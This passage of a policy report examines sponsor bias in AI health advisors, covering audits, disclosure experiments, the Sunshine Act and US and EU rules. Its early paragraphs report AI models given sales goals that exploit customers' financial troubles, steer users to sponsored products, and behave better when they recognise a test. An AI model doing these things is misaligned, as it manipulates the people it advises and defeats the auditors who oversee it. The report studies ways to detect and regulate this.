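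Auditors may guess wrong about which group a hidden commercial objective affects. The open models that Jiang and colleagues tested with an openly stated sales goal used customers' money troubles against them. The goal increased this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for these customers than for those who said money was no issue. The models exploited customers' admissions of knowing little slightly less than claims to be well informed, though an auditor might expect the opposite.

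Audit results also go out of date. An operator can rewrite a system prompt overnight, and a developer can change a model without changing its name. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 percent of trials, whereas the formula fitted in the original study implies about 71 percent. They think this is most likely because the name refers to several versions of the model, though differences between the two tests may also have contributed. Repeating a fixed set of questions on unannounced dates would catch many such changes.

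A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would with real patients, so auditors should make their questions look like the ones patients send.

### What contracts, logs and whistleblowers add

Testing an advisor's answers, however thoroughly, cannot show why it favours a drug. A contract can show who paid, what they expected in return and whether the fee depended on sales. But the contract may be deliberately misleading, as Practice Fusion's was, so investigators should also ask for internal presentations and records of the negotiations.

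An auditor can use logs to see how the product treated real patients. A complete log includes the system prompt in force at the time, the documents the system retrieved and the links it displayed. From these, the auditor could find an instruction that lasted only two weeks, or one that applied only to members of a single employer's plan. She could also rerun a sample of past questions without the sponsor's instruction and compare the new answers with the originals. Because the questions came from patients, the model would be unlikely to treat them as a test.

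The operator may already have evidence from experiments that outsiders can't run. Software companies routinely show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. If an operator tested two descriptions of a drug this way and measured how many people ordered it, its records would give a better estimate of the wording's effect on orders than any study of prescriptions. These records contain private medical conversations, so an outside auditor would need strict rules on access. The operator could also delete them before anyone asked for them.

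A company can give an advisor a commercial bias without writing an instruction that an auditor could find. A team might train five versions, notice that one leads to more sales of a partner's drug, and release that one. Its system prompt would not reveal the bias, and its training data might not mention the partner. An employee who was present when the team chose could explain how it decided. The employee could also tell an auditor which patients and months to examine, so that the auditor could test a few dozen answers instead of searching through thousands. The auditor would still have to run that test, because employees can misunderstand what they saw or have a grudge. An auditor who finds an incriminating contract also has to test the advisor's answers, because a sponsor may have paid for influence that it never got.

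## What disclosure achieves and what the rules require

An audit can catch a hidden commercial objective only after the objective has begun to affect the advice. A disclosure rule makes a company reveal its interest at the start, so that patients and clinicians can take it into account. Lawmakers like such rules because they don't ban anything. But experiments with human advisors have found that people often fail to correct for a conflict of interest they know about, and that advisors can give worse advice after disclosing one.

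### Coins in a jar

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment in 2005, and Cain describes it in detail in his doctoral dissertation. They assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be either advisors or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in each of six coin jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. The advisors could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for the estimator.

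Some advisors earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. Some estimators did not learn of this conflict, while others read about it in large bold type just under the advisor's suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What raised the advisor's pay | Average suggestion | Excess over the advisor's own estimate |
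|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

After a disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by up to $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. They also tended to earn less. Hearing the true value of each jar in the last three rounds did not help them.

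*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisors might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel that misleading a listener is more acceptable once the listener has been warned. In follow-up tests, some advisors did exaggerate more after disclosing, but a smaller group held back for fear that obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence for the second reason was stronger, since people judged it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure.

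Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' side of the experiment online, using photographs of jars and simulated advice based on the 2005 averages. People who read a disclosure made errors 34 percent larger than those of people who received biased advice without one. This supports the finding that estimators can't undo the extra bias, but it doesn't confirm that disclosure creates that bias, because Robertson built it into the advice.

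Robertson also tested people who had no advisor. Their estimates were off by $11.65 on average, more than four times the error in the unconflicted advisors' own estimates. So an estimator who distrusted the advice had only her own poor guess to use instead. By this reasoning, a cardiologist, who has expertise to rely on, should gain more than a patient from learning who funds an AI advisor. However, Robertson cites an experiment in which physicians read summaries of drug research, and disclosing a conflict of interest had no significant effect on how likely they were to prescribe the drug.

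Cain, Loewenstein and Moore got similar results in a later experiment about house prices. A direct replication confirmed that advisors gave more biased advice after disclosing, but found little or no effect on how listeners used the advice. In the pooled data from the two studies, listeners still ended up with less money after a disclosure.

### The pressure to comply

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisors and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games with different prizes, mostly gift cards and chocolate bars. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred game A. Most of the advisors had a conflict of interest, because they would win a prize only if the chooser picked game B. Some of these advisors had to disclose the conflict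 in a written statement that ended "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

When a conflicted advisor recommended game B, 53 percent of choosers picked it without a disclosure and 81 percent with one. The disclosure made choosers trust the advice less, but they also felt more pressure to help the advisor and more uncomfortable about saying no. They could see both lists of prizes, so ignorance doesn't explain their choice. The stakes were low, though, and a patient deciding about surgery would have much more reason to resist than someone giving up a gift card.

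Loewenstein and colleagues report a role-play closer to medicine, in which people heard a recording of a "doctor" recommending a treatment. Some also heard him disclose that he would profit from it. They trusted him less but said they would find it harder to turn him down, because they feared that refusing might imply he was corrupt. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports the same fear in four experiments, three of which used medical scenarios.

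The pressure in the dice experiments eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the advisor, when the advisor did not know that the chooser had received it, when the chooser could change her mind later, or when she could decide in private. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home can usually decide in private and change her mind later. She also doesn't have to worry about offending the software, so this pressure is probably much weaker with an AI advisor than with a doctor. It could return if her doctor reads out the AI's recommendation and waits for an answer.

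A disclosure label can also make advice more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could lead readers to trust the blogger's expertise more, although the effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A patient who reads that a large drug company sponsors an advisor might likewise take the company's name as a sign of quality.

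### Replies from defenders of disclosure

Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisors could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. In a 2019 paper, Sah argued that disclosure reminds doctors of their duty to put patients first.

Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to identify. Many of Koch and Schmidt's advisors gave values outside the range they knew to be possible, and listeners often learned afterwards that the advice had been false. In Church and Kuang's experiment, any penalty a listener chose to impose was certain to fall on an advisor who had given bad advice. Real doctors with a conflict of interest often believe in what they recommend,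 and a patient who does badly can't tell whether the cause was bias or bad luck.

Cain is defending his own research here, but his argument fits medicine well. It may fit AI advisors less well, because an auditor who pools a thousand answers can show that an advisor favours a brand, which no patient can show from one conversation. If auditors published their results, patients and hospitals would get something like the feedback that made disclosure work in Koch and Schmidt's laboratory.

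Competition might also help. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisors compete for clients in another coin-jar experiment. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when clients can go elsewhere. Doctors can switch between reference tools fairly easily. Members of an employer's health plan can't easily switch insurers, so competition will do less to keep an insurer's assistant from favoring the insurer.

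An AI advisor has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but its designers could decide that labelling its advice makes it acceptable for the system to push harder. Listeners also remain vulnerable to persuasion despite disclosure. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning fell far short of undoing a chatbot's influence.

### What publishing payments changed

The federal Open Payments database discloses drug companies' gifts and fees to physicians nationwide. The best evidence on how disclosure affects prescribing comes from Massachusetts, which required companies to disclose these payments from 2009, several years before the federal law took effect. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives* (Chao and Larkin, 2023) followed 5,312 physicians and eight classes of drug for four years. After the state law took effect, Massachusetts physicians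 prescribed fewer of the marketed drugs than similar physicians in other states. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared counties on either side of the state border and found that prescribing fell in all three classes studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

Neither study found that every physician responded. Chao and Larkin found no decline among the doctors who took the largest payments. UCLA Anderson Review quotes their conclusion that these doctors were "immune to disclosure" and that ending these conflicts of interest completely may require outright bans. The law thus seems to have mainly influenced doctors who worried about how accepting a free lunch would look.

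The newest national evidence shows almost no effect of disclosure on generic prescribing. In 2021 Open Payments began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, compared about 440,000 of these clinicians with physicians, whose payments were already public. The generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than physicians' did, or about one prescription in 430. The researchers call this difference likely clinically insignificant. Generics already made up more than 80 percent of prescriptions in both groups, which left little room for improvement, and the expansion came during the pandemic.

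Drug companies adjusted what they paid. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared meals and travel paid for by four large companies in Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with those in neighbouring states that did not. After the federal law, nearly 900 fewer physicians a year received meals in the average neighbouring state, relative to the state with the older law. Travel payments showed no clear change in the main analysis. However, *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that orthopaedic surgeons received more payments after the law, mostly for food and drink, though the median value was lower. Smaller payments may not protect patients much, since Carey and colleagues found that payments of $20 or less had nearly the same effect on prescribing as payments in general.

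Patients have responded to disclosure even less than doctors have. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, ran a randomized trial with 1,903 patients of doctors who had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some patients received appointment reminders that disclosed these payments. They knew more about the payments than the other patients did, but they kept their appointments just as often and trusted their doctors just as much. The trial did not measure whether patients followed their doctors' advice. The results may also not apply to AI advisors, because most of the patients already had an appointment with a particular doctor, and changing doctors is much more trouble than asking a second chatbot.

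Complying with the law costs companies an estimated $180 million a year, according to Cheng and colleagues. Part of the law's value is to researchers, who used its disclosure records for much of the evidence on meals and prescribing. A public record of who funds AI advisors could also be useful to researchers, even if no patient ever looked at it.

### The rules that apply to AI advisors

No single US law requires an AI advisor to reveal who gains from its recommendations. Several laws cover part of the problem.

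| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Open Payments | Drug and device companies | Report payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals |
| FTC Act | Most for-profit businesses | Do not deceive consumers |
| FDA rules on drug promotion | Drugmakers and those acting for them | Balance a prescription drug's benefits with its risks |
| HTI-1 | Makers of certified medical-record software | Let clinicians look up facts about decision-support tools |
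| State laws on AI messages | Mostly clinics and hospitals | Tell patients when they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of AI | Identify chatbots as AI, and avoid harmful manipulation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Label advertisements and name who paid |

Open Payments generally requires a drugmaker to report a $16 lunch it buys for a doctor, but the same company can spend millions on advertising in the doctor's AI tool without reporting it. Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion would not have appeared in the database either, because a software company is neither a clinician nor a teaching hospital. The Anti-Kickback Statute can punish such a payment but doesn't require anyone to tell the patient about it.

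The FTC Act is probably the strongest existing protection against a sponsor that pays to appear in an answer. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. In 2020 the operators of LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that they had sold places in rankings they called objective. An operator that sold places in medical answers it had promised were independent would face much the same case.

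The act is weaker against insurers. Federal law leaves most regulation of insurance to the states, and many hospitals and some insurers are non-profits, which are largely outside the FTC's authority. Patients can't sue under the act themselves. An insurer could also argue that members know who runs its assistant, but they may not know that it has instructions to mention some drugs first.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates what drugmakers claim about prescription drugs. If a company paid an operator to make its model praise a drug, the FDA could treat the output as promotion and require it to include the drug's risks. FDA rules do not cover a model that favours a brand because of its training text, or an insurer that prefers a drug because of a rebate.

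The FDA also regulates some medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted certain decision-support functions. To qualify, software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. AEI, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argues that the FDA's approach could still keep useful AI out of medical records. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 gives developers more freedom, including in some cases where the software recommends only one option. A tool could meet the exemption's conditions by citing its studies and explaining its reasoning, without naming its advertisers. The exemption does not cover software for patients, but a chatbot that gives only general health information is usually not a device.

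HTI-1, a federal rule on health-information technology, comes closest to requiring what clinicians need. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) described the rule, which regulators announced in December 2023, as requiring more openness about how developers train AI for clinical decisions. The rule also requires makers of certified record software to let users see who funded the development of the decision-support tools they supply. This requirement would cover a drugmaker that paid for an alert's development, but not necessarily one that started advertising in a finished tool. It also may not cover a tool that a hospital connects to its records on its own.

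A similar duty to show an alert's funding already existed when Practice Fusion sold its alert to Purdue, and it did not prevent the scheme. Clinicians are unlikely to open a separate screen to find out who funded an alert they want to dismiss. Even information on the main screen may not help. In a University of Michigan study reported by Axios, an AI model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. The model's explanations highlighted body fat as the reason, which should have warned clinicians, but such explanations proved an unreliable safeguard.

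In December 2025 the health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the HTI-1 requirements for information about AI tools as part of a wider cut in regulation. Large hospital systems can demand the same information in their contracts, but small practices have less bargaining power and depend more on the federal rule.

State disclosure laws mostly cover the use of AI rather than who funds it. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and hospitals to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. It does not apply to insurers' AI assistants. SB 1120 does apply to insurers, but it governs who may refuse care. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, but neither the Texas notice nor the California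 one has to say whether the AI has a sponsor.

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots goes further. A chatbot that promotes a product must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business tie, and the law limits the use of what people type to choose or tailor advertisements. A similar law for every health chatbot would close much of the gap for patients, although an insurer could still argue that coverage advice is not advertising.

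The EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm since February 2025. Quietly favouring one of two suitable drugs would rarely meet that test. The act's duty to tell people they are talking to an AI is due to apply from August 2026, and it has the same limit as the American state laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the act's stricter requirements for medical devices that contain AI.

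The Digital Services Act is more useful on advertising. Platforms must label each advertisement, name who paid for it and explain the main reasons a user sees it. They may not use profiles built on health data to target advertisements. But these duties apply to online platforms, and lawyers have disagreed about when a chatbot counts as one. The act also defines an advertisement as something a platform shows for payment, so these duties would not cover an operator that steered patients to its own clinic.

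### Proposals for clinicians' tools

Nina Singh and Michelle Mello made more specific proposals in the medical journal *JAMA* in June 2026. According to a summary on Populer, they want AI tools for clinicians to label advertisements clearly, separate them from clinical answers, and strictly limit targeting based on a doctor's particular question. They also want health systems and professional organizations to keep overseeing the tools. They accept that subscriptions would avoid some of the risk, but note that advertising lets clinicians use the tools even if their employers don't subscribe.

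The limit on targeting would matter most. Separation keeps the text of an advertisement away from the model, but the doctor still reads both the advertisement and the model's answer. An advertisement for a blood thinner is most influential beside an answer about blood thinners, so a drug company will pay more to place it there. A strict limit would therefore cost companies such as Doximity, which sells advertising by medical condition, some of their most valuable business.

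Medical journals have had a similar rule for years. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors considers it best practice not to sell advertisements "intended to be juxtaposed with editorial content on the same product", as EBSCO quotes it. A journal can comply by moving the advertisement to another page, but a chat screen shows one answer at a time, so an AI tool would have to stop matching drug advertisements to the question.

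EBSCO urges doctors to avoid tools that carry drug advertisements. It sells a subscription-based clinical reference, DynaMed, and would gain if they took that advice, but its argument about the journals' rule doesn't depend on that interest. Journals adopted the rule because readers could reasonably doubt an article printed beside an advertisement for the drug it praised, and an AI answer beside such an advertisement gives them the same reason for doubt.

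### What a useful disclosure would contain

Many disclosures are too vague to use. Cain quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab that the firm, its employees, directors and consultants "may have" positions in the companies its research covers. The notice allows for every possibility, so an investor learns nothing about any particular recommendation. A health app's notice that it "may receive compensation from partners" would be no more useful.

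A patient needs to know who pays for the advisor, what that party gains from her decision, which reasonable options the answer left out, and whose instructions the advisor follows. She also needs a way to act on this information. In Robertson's experiments, disclosure improved people's guesses when an unbiased advisor was also available, but people were poor judges of when they needed one. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped only when people received both opinions at once, knew which one came from an advisor with a conflict of interest, and could see that it was slanted. A notice should therefore name a specific source of independent help instead of telling people to "seek advice elsewhere".

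For the woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose insurer refused her new drug, the assistant could show this before it answers her question about an appeal:

> We are your health insurer, and we run this assistant and write its instructions. If you appeal our refusal to cover your drug and win, we will pay most of its cost. We refused because we have no record that you tried methotrexate. If you did, your doctor can send us the record. We have told the assistant to mention our preferred drug, adalimumab, first. Its maker pays us a rebate. Etanercept and abatacept also treat your condition, but they are not on our preferred list. You can appeal until March 14. For free advice from someone we do not pay, you can contact a benefits adviser at the US Labor Department.

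The line about methotrexate is probably the most valuable, because it shows her how to win. The line about the rebate gives her a reason to question the order of the drugs, but no information about whether adalimumab is right for her. The insurer could show this notice without revealing the size of its rebate, which it would probably insist on keeping secret. New federal rules will give more detail about such payments to employers' plans, but not to the patients who take the drugs.

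The notice should come before the recommendation. People tend to stay close to the first suggestion they hear, even when they know it may be biased, so a warning given afterwards is likely to be less effective. The notice should appear again beside any button that orders a drug or drops an appeal. The experiments by Sah and colleagues suggest that she would feel less pressure to go along with the insurer if someone else, such as her employer or a state regulator, sent the notice.

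The assistant should show the notice only when the insurer has a stake in the choice, and should also explain why the recommended option is medically suitable. If the notice came with every answer, members would soon stop reading it. It could also lead them to reject good advice. Robertson found that disclosure may hurt people when an advisor with a conflict of interest gives unbiased advice, which was most of the time in his experiments. If a cheap generic works as well as a brand, for example, a warning about the insurer's savings might persuade a member to reject a drug that would save her money too.

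Clinicians need a shorter notice on the same screen as the answer. For an advertising-funded tool, the notice could name any company that advertised on the tool in the past year and makes one of the drugs in the answer. An auditor needs much more, including the dated system prompts, the contracts and a list of the documents the tool can search. The company that runs the tool could keep these from its competitors and still let an auditor check that the notice is true.

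### Separation, bans and audits

Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place and makes patients responsible for dealing with it. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. The main ways to do this for AI advisors, all of which have drawbacks, are to insulate the advice from the payments, ban the payments, or require outside tests.

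Separating advertisements from answers is the cheapest safeguard, and OpenEvidence and OpenAI already promise it. An operator must keep the two systems apart and give up the extra money it could earn by selling placement in answers. But outsiders can't easily confirm the separation, and it doesn't help with an insurer's assistant, because the company that would gain from biased answers also writes the instructions. An insurer would need a different separation, such as sending questions about appeals to an independent adviser paid from premiums.

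Bans work best where a payment has little value to the public. The European Union bans advertising prescription drugs to patients, so a chatbot there can't carry these ads even if they are clearly labeled. The US Constitution makes a similar ban difficult. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacies' prescription records to market drugs to doctors. Courts generally accept rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts more readily than rules that prohibit speech, which is one reason lawmakers keep choosing disclosure.

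A ban on drug advertising in clinicians' tools could also end free access. To replace its advertising revenue of about $150 million a year, OpenEvidence would have to charge each of its roughly 700,000 monthly users a little over $200 a year. Many hospitals could afford this, but a nurse practitioner in a small rural clinic might go back to an ordinary search engine, which also carries advertisements and may give worse answers. Public funding for a basic reference tool would keep access free for clinicians, at taxpayers' expense.

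Strict or uncertain rules can have the same effect as a ban. When OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU because of the EU's AI law, doctors there were no longer exposed to its advertisements, but they also lost access to its answers.

Mandatory audits leave free tools in place and can detect steering that nobody has disclosed. Suppose an auditor needs 740 answers to test one drug, and a clinician paid $150 an hour takes three minutes to score each answer. The scoring would take 37 hours and cost about $5,500. Testing 20 drugs would cost a little over $200,000, because making so many comparisons requires a stricter statistical threshold and therefore more answers per drug. OpenEvidence could pay that from about half a day's advertising revenue, but a start-up might struggle, especially if it had to repeat the audit after every major update.

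Who chooses the auditor may matter more than the price of the audit. If the operator chooses, the auditor has a conflict of interest of its own, because it could lose the contract by writing a harsh report. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and charging operators a fee based on their revenue, so that a start-up would pay less than OpenEvidence.
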